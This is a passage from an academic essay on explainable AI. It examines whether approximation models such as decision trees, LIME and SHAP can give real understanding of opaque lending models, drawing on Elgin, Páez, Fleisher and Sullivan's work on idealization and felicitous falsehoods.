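The reply depends on the claim that true explanations are out of reach, which is doubtful if the lender can truthfully tell an applicant what would have changed her result. The reply is stronger when someone has to judge the model as a whole, since a regulator reviewing a lending policy could collect a thousand counterfactuals and still want a summary. Mittelstadt and his co-authors allow for this. They describe approximation models as a "do it yourself kit" from which a trained user can work out her own explanations,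 and they conclude that reliable methods of both kinds are required, a milder position than the one Páez attributes to them. The remaining disagreement is about lay users. Páez would give them approximation models, provided that someone has disclosed the limits and tested the models on the people who will use them. Mittelstadt and his co-authors call the value of local approximations to non-experts "highly questionable".

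## The pragmatic account of understanding and its critics

The account of understanding behind Páez's argument comes from epistemology and the philosophy of science. Carl Hempel and other early philosophers of explanation regarded understanding as a psychological by-product of a good explanation and left it to psychologists. Philosophers returned to the subject when they looked more closely at working scientists, who learn a great deal from models they know to be false. On the pragmatic account, a person understands something to the extent that she can reason about it and deal with it successfully for some purpose. A representation can help her do that even if it isn't entirely true.

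### Felicitous falsehoods

The epistemologist Catherine Elgin defends the idea at length in *True Enough* (2017). She observes that scientists expect better models to replace their current ones, but don't expect the truth to replace models altogether. In an example from discussions of the book, astronomers who calculate orbits may treat a planet as a point with mass but no size. Elgin calls such a device a *felicitous falsehood*, which she defines as "an inaccurate representation whose inaccuracy does not undermine its epistemic function". The epistemic function is whatever the representation does to help people know or understand.

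In a passage that Páez quotes, Elgin says that a model may be true enough because it is approximately true, because it departs from the truth only in irrelevant respects, or because it fails only in cases nobody cares about. An approximation of the lender's model could be true enough in any of these ways. A tree that puts the income threshold at 30,000, when the opaque model's answers change at 30,200, is approximately true. A tree that tests income before debts misdescribes a network that processes both at once, but few users will care. A tree that is wrong about fifteen-year-olds does no harm if the lender never lends to them.

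The one-line rule "approve if income is high" is harder to judge. It matched the lender's model on 92 of 100 applicants and failed for all eight who had a low income and a guarantor. Those errors may not matter to a manager who wants a rough idea of the lending policy, but they matter to the eight applicants.

Some critics thought Elgin was advising people to believe falsehoods. In *Replies*, Elgin (2020) answers that the right attitude is *acceptance*, which means being willing and able to use a claim in inference or action when one's ends are cognitive. A physicist can accept, for certain calculations, that an atomic nucleus is a drop of liquid without believing it. Elgin adds that people should know which of the claims they accept are literally true. This condition is demanding for approximation models. The analyst who fitted the lender's rule knows that it is a simplification, but an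 applicant who finds it in a letter, with no warning attached, will probably just believe it, and her belief will be false.

Elgin also acknowledges that giving up literal truth has drawbacks. Joining any two literal truths with "and" makes a third, but felicitous falsehoods can't always be combined this way. Physicists sometimes model the nucleus as a liquid drop and sometimes as a rigid shell, but no nucleus is both, and the combined claim is useless. Local approximations have the same problem. In the experiment by Poyiadzi and his co-authors, the sign of a feature's weight depended on the size of the neighbourhood. Each fit may be good enough for its own region, but the fits don't combine into a single statement about what the feature does. Literal truths also stay true in a new context, whereas a tree that is good enough for a developer looking for gross errors may not be good enough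 for an applicant.

In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022), Elgin argues that scientists should, and not merely may, leave some features out, because too much information hides patterns. This is the most persuasive part of her view as it applies to opaque models, because a complete record of a network's arithmetic would be useless to a reader.

### Skill, context and dependence

Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks (2005), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, argue that understanding depends on who is trying to understand. In their view, scientists understand a phenomenon when they have a theory of it that meets the usual standards of logic and evidence and is *intelligible* to them. A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can see roughly what follows from it without exact calculation. For example, someone who pictures a gas as moving molecules can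 see without an equation that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often.

Scientists' standards of intelligibility change over time. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez repeats de Regt's example of gravity. In the seventeenth century, most natural philosophers thought a theory of mechanics was intelligible only if bodies acted on each other by contact. After Newton's success, their successors took action at a distance as a model of intelligibility. By the same reasoning, a decision tree with twenty questions may be intelligible to a loan officer but not to an applicant.

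Daniel Wilkenfeld (2013), in *Understanding as Representation Manipulability*, argues that a person understands a thing if she has a mental representation of it that she can alter in small ways to draw useful inferences about the thing or handle it effectively. Context determines which alterations matter and what counts as effective. Someone who understands the lender's model can picture a refused applicant, add a guarantor and work out the new result. On this view, a printed tree gives a reader no understanding until she has absorbed enough of it to do this.

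Stephen Grimm says that the object of understanding is a system whose parts depend on one another, such as the New York subway. Someone who understands why one train is late grasps a small part of that system, for example that a closed track has sent two lines through the same station. Páez relies on this idea when he merges understanding-why with objectual understanding.

But the merger also gives critics an argument against Páez. Nearly all epistemologists think understanding-why requires truth, so if it is a small-scale form of objectual understanding, perhaps objectual understanding requires truth as well. Páez therefore needs a separate argument that understanding-why is compatible with falsehood. Some researchers also doubt the merger. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on open problems in making AI systems understandable, warns that methods for explaining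 single predictions and global approximations may not provide the same type of understanding. It finds no consensus on which philosophical account of understanding suits AI explanations.

### What varies with the purpose

The pragmatic part of the account is that the standards for an approximation vary with the situation. Its purpose determines which features of the opaque model matter, and its audience determines how complicated it can be. Together, purpose and audience determine how much error is tolerable, and where. This doesn't make understanding a matter of opinion. For example, an applicant might need a tree that agrees with the opaque model for at least 95 of every 100 people in her position. Her needs set that threshold, but whether the tree meets it depends on how often it actually agrees with the model.

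Elgin adds two requirements. A model must *denote* its target, which means that it must be a model of that thing. It must also *exemplify* some feature, by having the feature and drawing attention to it, so that people can properly attribute the feature to the target. Her example in *Replies* is the Hardy–Weinberg model in genetics. If a gene has two variants, with shares *p* and *q* = 1 − *p* in the population, the model predicts the makeup of the next generation:

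two copies of the first variant: p²; one of each: 2pq; two copies of the second: q²

With *p* = 0.7, that gives 49%, 42% and 9%. The model assumes random mating, an infinite population, so that chance has no effect, and no selection, migration or mutation. No real population meets these conditions, but the model is still useful because it isolates the contribution of one real factor, the reshuffling of genes between generations. A biologist who finds that only 4% of a population, rather than the predicted 9%, have two copies of the second variant has reason to ask whether those individuals are dying young.

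The pragmatic account can use exemplification to reject some approximations that have very high fidelity. An example is a rule based on address that imitates a loan model with no access to addresses. The rule may be true enough as a description of who gets loans, but it fails as a description of what the model responds to, however many decisions it matches, because it exemplifies a feature that the model lacks.

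### Whether understanding needs a correct explanation

Michael Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding Without Explanation*, defends the simpler view that to understand why something happens is to grasp a correct explanation of it. Kareem Khalifa goes further and claims, in a passage that Páez quotes, that ideas about the epistemology of explanation can capture everything philosophically relevant about scientific understanding "without loss". If either is right, looking for understanding still means looking for explanations.

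The usual counterexample is the orrery, which can show someone why planets seem to move backwards without giving her the words for it. To rule out luck, Elgin suggests asking her to show what would happen if, say, Mercury were further from the sun. If her demonstrations remain correct, Elgin sees no reason to deny that she understands. But Strevens can accept all of this. The apparent backward motion comes from the relative motion of the planets, which the orrery displays, so she has grasped a correct explanation without words. The example therefore shows that understanding need not be verbal, which is a weaker conclusion than Elgin wants.

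Elgin's other example is more troublesome for Strevens. Galileo asked what would happen if heavy bodies fell faster than light ones and someone tied a light stone to a heavy one. The light stone should hold the heavy one back, yet the pair weighs more than either stone and should fall faster than both. Elgin says Galileo explained nothing but still enabled people to understand that bodies must fall at the same rate. Strevens could answer that Galileo proved that they do without explaining why. The dispute seems to be partly about what "understand" means.

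De Regt objects to Khalifa's account that a student who knows only that carbon dioxide is warming the earth has the explanation but lacks understanding. A defender of Khalifa might reply that she knows one very thin explanation and that her understanding will grow as she learns more explanations, including more detailed ones. This reply is reasonable, but it brings the two sides close together, because both would now test the student by asking her what would happen under other conditions. They would still disagree about whether everything she relies on has to be true.

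Moderate factivists, among them Jonathan Kvanvig, take a middle position. They hold that the central claims behind someone's understanding must be true and that falsehoods are harmless at the edges. Emma Gordon argues, for example, that Copernicus understood the motion of the earth although he wrongly thought that the sun had an absolute position, because that error was not central to his view. Elgin replies that Copernicus also thought the earth's orbit was a circle, which is harder to push to the edge. And physicists understand gases by means of a strictly false law:

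PV = nRT

Here P is pressure, V volume, n the amount of gas, T temperature and R a constant. The law would hold exactly only for molecules that took up no room and did not attract one another.

Tamer Nawar proposes that defenders of truth replace the ideal gas law with "approximately, PV = nRT" or "as an idealization, PV = nRT". Elgin answers that the first is only sometimes a suitable premise for the inferences physicists make, and the second never is. She is right about the second, because nobody can calculate a pressure from the bare statement that a formula is an idealization. But a physicist who uses the false law to calculate 100,000 pascals and reports "about 100,000" reaches a true conclusion, and a moderate factivist could say that this conclusion is the central claim.

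Moderate factivism handles the lender's rule sensibly. The rule is right that high income helps, but it also implies, falsely, that no one on a low income gets a loan. That error is peripheral for the manager but central for an applicant with a guarantor, so she doesn't understand her position. But whether an error is central then depends on who is asking and why, so moderate factivists also make understanding depend on purpose.

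### The burnt house and the fallen bridge

The main argument for requiring truth in understanding-why rests on the philosopher Duncan Pritchard's example of a man who blames vandals for a house fire that faulty wiring caused. Páez replies with the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics, which is strictly false, to find out why a bridge collapsed. Páez concludes that truth is a reasonable requirement only in simple cases, where someone can list all the relevant causes.

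The homeowner is wrong about the cause, whereas the engineer is right about it, say a corroded joint, and wrong only in the background theory that helped her find it. The cases would be parallel if she blamed the wind when the joint was at fault, but then nobody would say that she understood the collapse, even if her physics were perfect. So a factivist can accept that the engineer understands the collapse and still insist that the explanation itself must be true.

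The engineer in Páez's example succeeds because Newtonian physics is very nearly true for bridges. Even for debris falling at 50 metres per second, relativity changes the Newtonian figure for momentum by only about one part in 70 trillion. The example shows that approximate truths can give understanding, which few factivists need to deny.

Páez also gives the example of an economist who explains a sudden rise in inflation with a model that can't be literally true. This example is better, because economic models simplify far more. But Páez stipulates that the explanation is successful, and it is hard to see how it could be unless the model identified something that really did drive prices up.

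Elgin has stronger cases, such as the Hardy–Weinberg model, which assumes an infinite population. No finite population meets that assumption even approximately. Still, it is true that a biologist can usually ignore the effect of chance in a large population. In a population of 10,000 with *p* = 0.7, for example, chance typically moves *p* by about 0.003 in a generation. Insa Lawler argues that understanding consists in extracting truths like this one and leaving the falsehoods behind. Soazig Le Bihan, in *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods*, similarly gives falsehoods only instrumental value, and she thinks this is the best reading of Elgin's own work.

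Elgin rejects this reading. She doubts that scientists can extract the supposed truth from the model, since the model may be their only access to the phenomenon and their only reason to believe that truth. She admits that she hasn't proved that falsehoods can't be eliminated. But she cites Paul Teller, who argues that all of science consists of idealizations. Even a statement of the speed of sound in a sample of air is an idealization, because temperature and pressure vary slightly within the sample, so sound has no single exact speed in it.

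This argument is much weaker for a trained model than for air. If a tree suggests that a guarantor would have reversed a refusal, an analyst can check by querying the lender's network, and she then no longer needs the tree as a reason to believe it. She can also state truthfully how well the tree matches the network overall, for example "this tree agrees with the model on 92 of these 100 applicants". The approximate truths can be extracted from the tree, and they seem to provide most of the understanding.

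However, a user still needs the tree to reason with, since nobody predicts a decision from a figure for overall agreement. She follows the branches as though they were the model's own rules, and while she does so she relies on something strictly false. Elgin is right about that practice, but it doesn't follow that the falsehood contributes to understanding in any way other than making the tree small enough to use.

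### Comforting falsehoods

If the purpose determines what is true enough, a false but soothing story might qualify. Suppose the lender tells every refused applicant that she narrowly missed the income threshold. Applicants feel better and complain less, so the story serves the purpose of keeping customers calm.

Elgin's definition of acceptance excludes this case, because calming customers is not a cognitive end. The case also fails on performance, because an applicant who believes the story will expect a slightly higher income to get her a loan, and many such applicants will be wrong.

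Elgin gives a fuller answer in reply to Lisa Warenski, who asks how her view can condemn a story that many people found convincing. Warenski's example is the Central Park Five, Black and Latino teenagers whom New York courts convicted of a crime they did not commit. Warenski says the story first reported was coherent, at least to white New Yorkers. Elgin replies that believing a story is coherent doesn't make it coherent. The teenagers had confessed under duress, their confessions contradicted one another, and they could not have travelled between the two crime scenes in the time available. In any case, her standard is reasonableness rather than coherence. She finds a set of commitments acceptable only if no available alternative is more reasonable, and white New Yorkers had access to a better account.

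This standard can also handle a subtler case, in which a lender chooses a respectable cognitive purpose that happens to suit it. The lender says it only wants to give applicants a rough idea of how most decisions go, and offers the rule "approve if income is high", which matches the model in 92 cases out of 100. This rule fails the standard because "approve if income is high or there is a guarantor" matches the model in all 100 cases and is hardly longer.

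The word "available" is the weak point. The applicant can't query the model, so she can't find the better rule. If only her own evidence counts, the lender's secrecy lowers the standard its explanation has to meet. The best repair is to count every alternative the person giving the explanation could have found with reasonable effort, and to judge errors by the recipient's purposes. Elgin leaves such standards to communities of inquirers, who set rules they think serve their shared ends. That may work for physicists, but a lender and the people it refuses often have opposed ends, so someone other than the lender, such as a regulator, would have to decide whose purposes count.

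### Understanding as success

Páez develops his account in *Axe the X in XAI* by arguing against Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher, who claimed in 2021 that no amount of complexity makes a thing unexplainable. They say one can explain why a network put an image in one class by listing all the network's weights and the image's input values and deducing the output from them. In their view, if such a deduction explains the output of a network with ten weights, it also explains the output of one with ten million.

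Páez objects that nobody could interpret a network's weights in terms of the original inputs. This is true, but Erasmus and his co-authors never promised that people could follow the explanation. Páez also objects that nobody can verify which of many equivalent settings of the weights produced the output. Here he seems to confuse two problems. The training data may not single out one setting, but a developer who has the trained network can read off the setting it has. His best objection is that Hempel's theory of explanation, one of the four that Erasmus and his co-authors apply, requires general laws, whereas a list of one network's weights contains only particular facts.

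Páez also grants that a trained network doesn't behave randomly, which removes one of his 2019 reasons for thinking true explanations impossible. A true explanation may then exist, but no one can grasp it. Páez can take this as a reason to aim for understanding, but Strevens could do so just as easily, because he also holds that an explanation nobody grasps gives no understanding.

The positive half of the chapter treats understanding as a *success concept*, meaning that a person understands only if she can use what she knows. Páez draws on de Regt and on Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, for whom understanding is the ability to say correctly what would happen if things were different. An examiner can then watch what people do instead of guessing at their mental pictures, and can give different users different tests.

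Kuorikoski and Ylikoski insist that answers to what-if questions be true. Páez drops this condition, partly because many claims about what would have happened can't be verified. That reason is fair for the climate or the economy but weak for a machine-learning model that an examiner can query, because she can check nearly every answer against the model itself. Testing for success in machine learning therefore largely means checking whether the answers are true.

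Páez says using an approximation model correctly is evidence of understanding the opaque model. But someone who applies the lender's one-line rule correctly will still wrongly predict a refusal for each of the eight low-income applicants with a guarantor. Elgin discusses a creationist who competently teaches the theory of evolution without accepting it. She says the teacher understands the theory but not how the diversity of life came about. A user may likewise master a tree and still misunderstand the model it approximates, so the examiner has to mark her answers against the model rather than the tree.

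The chapter adds that an approximation should be "causal enough" for its users. Páez complains that counterfactual methods commonly change one input and hold the rest fixed, as if a person's income could rise while her job, hours and debts stayed the same. She can learn from these methods how to change the output, but not why it changes. The complaint is fair, but a tree fitted only to the lender's decisions also lacks information about how jobs affect debts. Páez hopes that research on causal machine learning will help, but does not specify what form a sufficiently causal approximation would take.

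More recently, *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (Stuart 2025) also connects understanding with ability. It considers whether opaque algorithms hinder science if one of science's main aims is to understand the world, and makes skill central to the answer. This emphasis on skill suggests a stricter test than Páez's. One could reasonably doubt that a loan officer has understanding if she can predict decisions only with the tree in front of her, even if the tree is a useful tool.

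In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) asks whether neural networks themselves understand anything, but defines understanding broadly enough to cover people too. An agent understands some property of a system if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, is stably connected to the system and supports reliable predictions. Memorizing cases doesn't count, because the agent must have compressed them into a pattern. By this definition, a person who has memorized 100 loan decisions understands nothing about the lender's model, while one who has learned the income rule understands it a little.

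Freeborn's conclusion about networks is less encouraging for approximation models. He argues that networks often understand their subjects, but in a fractured way, with many locally reliable pieces and few unifying principles. If so, a neat tree gives a false impression of the network's organization even where it matches its decisions. This might not matter to an applicant, but it would matter to an engineer who inferred from the tree that the network would behave consistently on unfamiliar cases.

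### Whether understanding is the right goal

Unlike the critics discussed so far, Maya Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, doubts that people should try to understand opaque models. She argues that words such as "interpretable" and "understandable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can tell whether a technical method has made an algorithm interpretable. She also argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as good grounds for a decision or an assurance that it doesn't discriminate. In her view, people who insist on interpretability mistake one possible solution for the problem. For example, a regulator who suspects a lender of discriminating against women doesn't need to understand the lender's model to compare how the lender treats men and women with similar finances.

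Páez's success concept is a fairly good answer to the charge of vagueness, since it replaces the word "understand" with tasks that people can pass or fail. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* also tries to clarify the vocabulary, by making understanding the fundamental concept. Krishnan's point about ends is harder to answer, and some philosophers who work on explanation now take it into account. In *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, Boge argues that to say why anyone should explain a successful black box, one has to separate the immediate aim of explaining some aspect of it from the ultimate aims that the explanation serves.

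The need for understanding depends on the aim. Statistics can reveal discrimination across a population, but a refused applicant can't learn from them what to change or which mistake to contest. For her, some understanding of the decision is part of the aim itself. Her case supports Páez, although she may need so little understanding that a few queries would provide it.

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021), in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, make a similar argument about trust in medicine. They hold that a doctor has good reason to believe an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning it gives correct results most of the time. Evidence for reliability includes formal testing, checks that results hold up when conditions change, a record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. None of this requires seeing inside the algorithm. They add that if the algorithm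 is made transparent, the doctor still needs a reason to trust whatever made it transparent. A doctor using an approximation tree, for example, would need evidence of its fidelity before relying on it.

Durán and Jongsma seem to have the stronger argument about whether to believe an output. A tree that makes a diagnosis look sensible is much weaker evidence than 10,000 correct diagnoses. But a doctor can't tell from a record of 95% accuracy whether today's patient is among the other 5%, and the record may no longer apply when the hospital buys a new scanner. Knowing what the algorithm responds to can help with both problems. Durán and Jongsma also say that reliability justifies a doctor in believing a result, but that she must still deliberate about what to do for the patient.

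In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper with more than forty authors, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) make the most sweeping recent case against explanation as a goal. They argue that approximation models face a dilemma. If an approximation is completely faithful, the original is no longer a black box. Otherwise, the approximation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They propose that qualified experts verify a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, and they distinguish *trust*, which may rest on understanding, from *reliance*, which needs only consistent and verifiable performance.

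The dilemma leaves out an approximation whose errors someone has measured and located, such as the lender's rule with a note about guarantors. That rule is not completely faithful, but its users know where it fails. Afroogh and colleagues also cite Hoffman's review of 34 explanation systems, which found that most gave shallow explanations and that interactive systems helped users most. These findings are a good reason to build better tools, but they don't count against understanding as a goal.

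In the lender's case, experts can verify whether borrowers repaid their loans, but not whether a refused applicant would have repaid one. The model may have refused her by mistake, and repayment records wouldn't show it. To challenge the refusal, she needs to know something about why the model made it.

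## The comparison with idealized models in science

The most direct defence of approximation models compares them with idealized models in science, which supply many of Elgin's felicitous falsehoods. Physicists learn about gases from the ideal gas model, even though it falsely assumes that molecules take up no room. The falsehoods in a decision tree may be just as harmless. Philosophers have developed this comparison to answer the *rationalization objection*, which holds that approximation models give plausible stories about a decision and not its actual reasons.

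### Why critics call the explanations rationalizations

Rudin argues that explanations of an opaque model "must be wrong" in places, because if an approximation matched the model perfectly, people could use the approximation to make the decisions and wouldn't need the opaque model. She adds that if an approximation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are incorrect. People who can't tell whether a given explanation is correct can't trust it, and so can't trust the model either.

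The argument about perfect fidelity works well for a small global tree, because a lender whose tree always agreed with its neural network should use the tree instead. The argument doesn't work for local approximations. A LIME explanation could match the network perfectly for applicants who closely resemble one person and still be useless for deciding anyone else's case, so the lender would still need the network. The argument also doesn't work for outsiders, since a journalist who perfectly reconstructed a secret credit formula could not make the lender give up the original.

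In the remaining tenth of cases, which worry Rudin, the lender can see that the rule and the model disagree, because it has both answers. It is unlikely to send the rule "approve if income is high" to a low-income applicant whom the model has just approved. But comparing answers doesn't catch a rule that gives the same answer as the model for a different reason. Rudin considers this the more important problem, and illustrates it with a recidivism score that seemed to depend on race when journalists approximated it. Such errors occur in cases where the rule and the model agree, so the share of bad explanations may be well over a tenth.

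An explanation can also be accurate but leave out too much. Rudin's example is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that a network responds to. For one photograph of an animal, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". The maps showed which parts of the photograph the network responded to, but not how it used them. Researchers who print only the map for the correct label give readers false confidence in both the map and the network. Rudin would rather call most such explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

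Babic and colleagues made the charge of rationalization explicit in 2021, writing that methods of this kind generate rationales after the fact, which need not be the actual reasons for a prediction or have any causal relation to it. They called the apparent benefit "fool's gold" because people falsely think they understand the model better. They called this false impression "ersatz understanding".

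The philosopher Will Fleisher, who defends the methods, set out the objection in 2022 as an argument with three premises:

1. An approximation model does not compute the same function as the opaque model.
2. It is imperfectly faithful, so the two models sometimes give different outputs.
3. An explanation with both of these defects probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.

It follows that approximation models probably don't provide significant understanding. "Function" has to mean something like "procedure" here. In the mathematical sense, two models that always gave the same outputs would compute the same function, so the first two premises would be equivalent.

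Fleisher's opponents conclude that the understanding approximations provide is fake. He restates this more mildly as the claim that they provide too little understanding to serve the purposes for which people want explanations. He accepts that approximations work differently from the original, which is why people build them, and that they sometimes disagree with it. But successful scientific models have both defects, so he denies that these defects make understanding unlikely.

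### Idealization in gases, bats and LIME

For Fleisher, someone understands why a thing happened if she grasps an explanation of it, meaning she accepts the explanation and can use its information about *causal patterns*. A causal pattern is a regularity in what would change if someone altered one factor and left the others alone. He takes this idea from the philosopher of science Angela Potochnik, who argues that the world contains too many such patterns for any useful model to include them all, so modellers have to misrepresent some of what is there. Fleisher distinguishes an idealization from a mistake by three marks.

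One feature of idealized models is that they simplify. The ideal gas law, for example, ignores the size of molecules and the attraction between them. The van der Waals equation accounts for both and is more accurate, but it is harder to use, and for a gas at low pressure it gives nearly the same answer.

Another mark is *flagging*, an idea he draws partly from Strevens. When a physicist sets the effect of molecular interactions to zero, every trained reader knows that the value is false. Because it is so obviously false, readers understand the physicist to mean that interactions make no relevant difference under these conditions. A more accurate equation would include the interactions and so hide how little they matter.

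The remaining mark is a focus on a specific causal pattern. The gas law shows how pressure, volume and temperature vary together, but Fleisher's main example comes from biology. A vampire bat has to feed every night, and one that finds no food may receive regurgitated blood from another bat. Biologists explain how this sharing could evolve by modelling it as a repeated game in which two bats both do better in the long run by returning favours. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, although real bat populations are finite and reproduce sexually. Finite population size and sexual reproduction both affect which traits spread, and the modellers leave them out because those effects would obscure the benefit of returning favours.

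Fleisher finds all three marks in LIME. It simplifies, because a person could work through its linear model with pen and paper. It flags, because it greys out the regions of a photograph that it treats as unimportant, which let its developers show that a classifier was using snow to tell wolves from huskies. It focuses, because it considers only small changes to the input. Suppose an applicant would have got her loan if her income had been slightly higher, or if she had paid off all her debts. LIME may give income a large weight and debts none. Fleisher thinks this omission helps her, since people can make small changes more easily than enormous ones.

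These last two marks are in tension, however. If LIME gives debts a weight of zero, that may mean that debts make no difference, or that they make a difference which the method has set aside, perhaps only because the analyst limited LIME to five features and debts came sixth. A biologist who reads that a population is infinite knows why the modeller chose that assumption, but an applicant who reads a list of weights doesn't know why her debts are missing from it. If she concludes that they are irrelevant, she may be badly wrong.

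The marks are also easy to acquire. The rule "Approve anyone who lives near the river" is simple, treats income as irrelevant and draws attention to one pattern, but it may have nothing to do with how the lender's model works. Fleisher recognizes this, and treats the marks as evidence of idealization only for a model that also succeeds by the usual standards, such as making correct predictions. The case for an explanation then depends mostly on those standards, and the marks mainly show that falsehood alone is no reason to reject it.

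Fleisher concludes only that nothing in principle prevents methods such as LIME from providing understanding, so researchers have no reason to abandon them. He acknowledges that current methods often give conflicting explanations of the same decision, that attackers can fool some of them, and that successful uses may be fairly rare at present. His argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks the methods can only produce an illusion of understanding, but it doesn't give a bank grounds for sending LIME explanations to its customers now.

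Fleisher also sets a stricter standard for explanations given to people who lose a loan, a job or their freedom because of a decision. They deserve to know the reasons that are supposed to justify it, and he says those reasons have to be true. A lender that blames a low income when something else drove the refusal has failed to respect the applicant's right to an explanation. So he accepts some falsehood in explanations, but not in the main reason given in a refusal letter, which is often the only part the applicant cares about.

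### A test for legitimate distortions

In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of how nitrogen pollution spreads. To save computation, the model let nitrogen from roads travel only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This was a deliberate falsehood with a sensible purpose, like those physicists use to model gases. But it made the model attribute too much of the pollution to farms and too little to highways, and the limit later had to be dropped. Sullivan (2024) uses the case in *SIDEs* (short for "Separating Idealization from Deceptive 'Explanations'") to ask what separates a good idealization from a bad one, given that both are false and both make a model simpler.

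Her framework has five features. The right-hand column of the table applies them to a letter that explains a refusal to a loan applicant.

| Feature | What it covers | In the refusal letter |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the explanation is for | Helping the applicant understand the refusal |
| Idealization practice | The methods that introduce distortions, and what justifies them | Leaving out whatever made no difference |
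| Ideals | The values behind the practice | Simplicity, and keeping every real difference-maker |
| Rules | Tests that make those values measurable | Removing the omitted features must leave the decision unchanged |
| User-facing explanation | What the user actually receives | A short statement of the reason and its limits |

An idealization fails if it falls short on any of these features, or if they don't fit together. For example, a method might correctly identify what influenced the model's output, but the lender might word the letter so that the applicant misreads it.

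Sullivan adopts Strevens's *minimalist* view of idealization as a working hypothesis about the practice, since developers of explanation methods often say they want to isolate the few features that drove a decision. On this view, a good model contains the factors that made a difference to the outcome, and the modeller may distort only the factors that made none. To tell them apart, the modeller removes a factor and checks whether the outcome still follows from the rest. The ideal gas law meets this standard at low pressure because adding the interactions between molecules back in hardly changes its predictions.

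Sullivan's test is stricter than Fleisher's standard. The model of the bats leaves out difference-makers, which Potochnik allows but the minimalist rule does not. An explanation could therefore fail Sullivan's test and still be a legitimate idealization on Potochnik's account, as long as its users know what it leaves out and why.

Sullivan proposes three ways to turn the minimalist ideal into a test. In the notation used so far, *f* is the opaque model, *g* is the approximation and X is the full set of features for one case:

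map: g(x) = f(x) for every input x

elimination: f(X − Y) = f(X) for every group Y of features that *g* treats as irrelevant

probabilistic: the chance that the chosen rule holds for an input is greater than a threshold *t*

The lender's one-line rule, "approve if income is high", fails the map test because it disagrees with *f* on eight applicants in 100. It passes a probabilistic version with *t* at 0.9 and fails one with *t* at 0.95. The elimination test gives a separate result for each decision. The rule treats guarantors as irrelevant. It passes for a high-income applicant, because *f* still approves the application when the analyst removes the guarantor. It fails for a low-income applicant whom *f* approves only with a guarantor.

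The elimination test has to cover groups of features as well as single ones. Suppose an applicant has a high income and a guarantor, and a bad explanation treats both as irrelevant. The model still approves her if the analyst removes either one, and refuses her only if both are removed. With 20 supposedly irrelevant features, a single decision requires checking 2²⁰ groups, slightly over a million, so in practice an analyst would have to check only a sample.

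Even a complete check can miss what an applicant most needs to know. Suppose the model refused someone with a low income and no guarantor, and the rule attributes the refusal to her income. The rule passes the check because she has no guarantor for the analyst to remove, although a guarantor would have got her the loan. To catch this, the analyst would need to try adding features too. The analyst also has to decide what "removing" a feature means, because a model normally expects an entry in every field. Replacing an applicant's income with zero may give a very different result from replacing it with the average.

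The map test has the opposite fault of being too strict. A real gas never has exactly the pressure that the ideal gas law predicts, so the law would fail the test meant to explain its success. The test therefore needs some tolerance, and how much depends on the purpose. Sullivan suggests that a probabilistic rule may suit a developer looking for bugs or bias. But the most probable reason for a refusal is of little use to an applicant who wants to know the actual one.

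### Why current methods often fail it

Sullivan judges that LIME and SHAP, which score the importance of features, have a problem with their purpose even before anyone measures anything. LIME's developers wanted it to establish trust. But a patient may trust a doctor's diagnosis without understanding it, while other people trust a decision only after following the reasoning. An explanation that serves one of these aims may not serve the other, so aiming for "trust" does not settle which features an explanation may leave out.

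The methods also do badly on the rules. Sullivan cites a comparison in which the best method agreed with the opaque model only about 85% of the time, and LIME often scored lower. She thinks even 80% agreement may be too little to show that an explanation has captured what caused the decisions. Other researchers have built classifiers for which LIME and SHAP fail to show the most important feature, which suggests that the methods don't reliably pass the elimination test, but Sullivan knew of no experiment that had applied that test directly. Her conclusion that failure is widespread therefore rests on indirect evidence and on the assumption that the methods are meant to be minimalist. The evidence gives good reason to doubt that they distort only what is irrelevant, but it doesn't show how often they distort something that matters.

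Sullivan argues that the problem also applies to counterfactual explanations, even though they are true of the opaque model itself. A method still has to select its statement from a huge number of equally true ones, and that selection relies on a view about which differences matter. A true statement can mislead if it was selected for the wrong purpose.

She illustrates this with *recourse*, which means telling people what they can change to reverse a decision. Suppose the lender's model rejects a woman it would have approved had she been a man. Her sex may be the biggest difference-maker, but advice on recourse can't mention it because she can't act on it. The lender instead advises her to earn 4,000 more. This advice is true, feasible and useful, but it conceals the discrimination, and it deceives her if she takes it as an explanation of why the model rejected her.

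Recourse also needs facts about the world, such as what a higher income would require of the applicant. Advice must take these facts into account even if the model ignores them, whereas an explanation of the model need not. Sullivan separates the *model-model question* of how an approximation represents an opaque model from the *model-world question* of how features are related in the world. Good advice needs at least a rough causal model of how a person's circumstances affect one another, and a survey she cites found that most work on recourse didn't try to supply one. Many researchers have also evaluated such advice by asking whether users understand the model's decisions, when they should have asked whether users could follow the advice.

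Some of her remedies are simple. A lender that offers recourse should present it as a recommendation, make clear that it doesn't explain the refusal, and test whether applicants find it feasible. She thinks a method that estimates probable effects may be good enough where nobody has full causal knowledge.

Her more ambitious remedy is to use several imperfect explanations together instead of a single minimalist one. Chemists already do this with two theories of chemical bonding that make incompatible assumptions, because each is good at something the other isn't. An analyst could likewise run LIME, SHAP and a counterfactual method on the same decision and look for what the explanations have in common. This would also make deception harder. In one set of experiments, an attack designed for LIME did not work on SHAP, although attacks designed for SHAP did affect LIME.

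But someone has to decide how to weigh conflicting explanations, and chemists can draw on a long record of successful predictions to tell when each of their theories works. Sullivan admits that she has no simple rule for combining the explanations and that several at once can confuse people. She suspects that the approach may be useful only to engineers auditing a model, in which case it would do little for the refused applicant.

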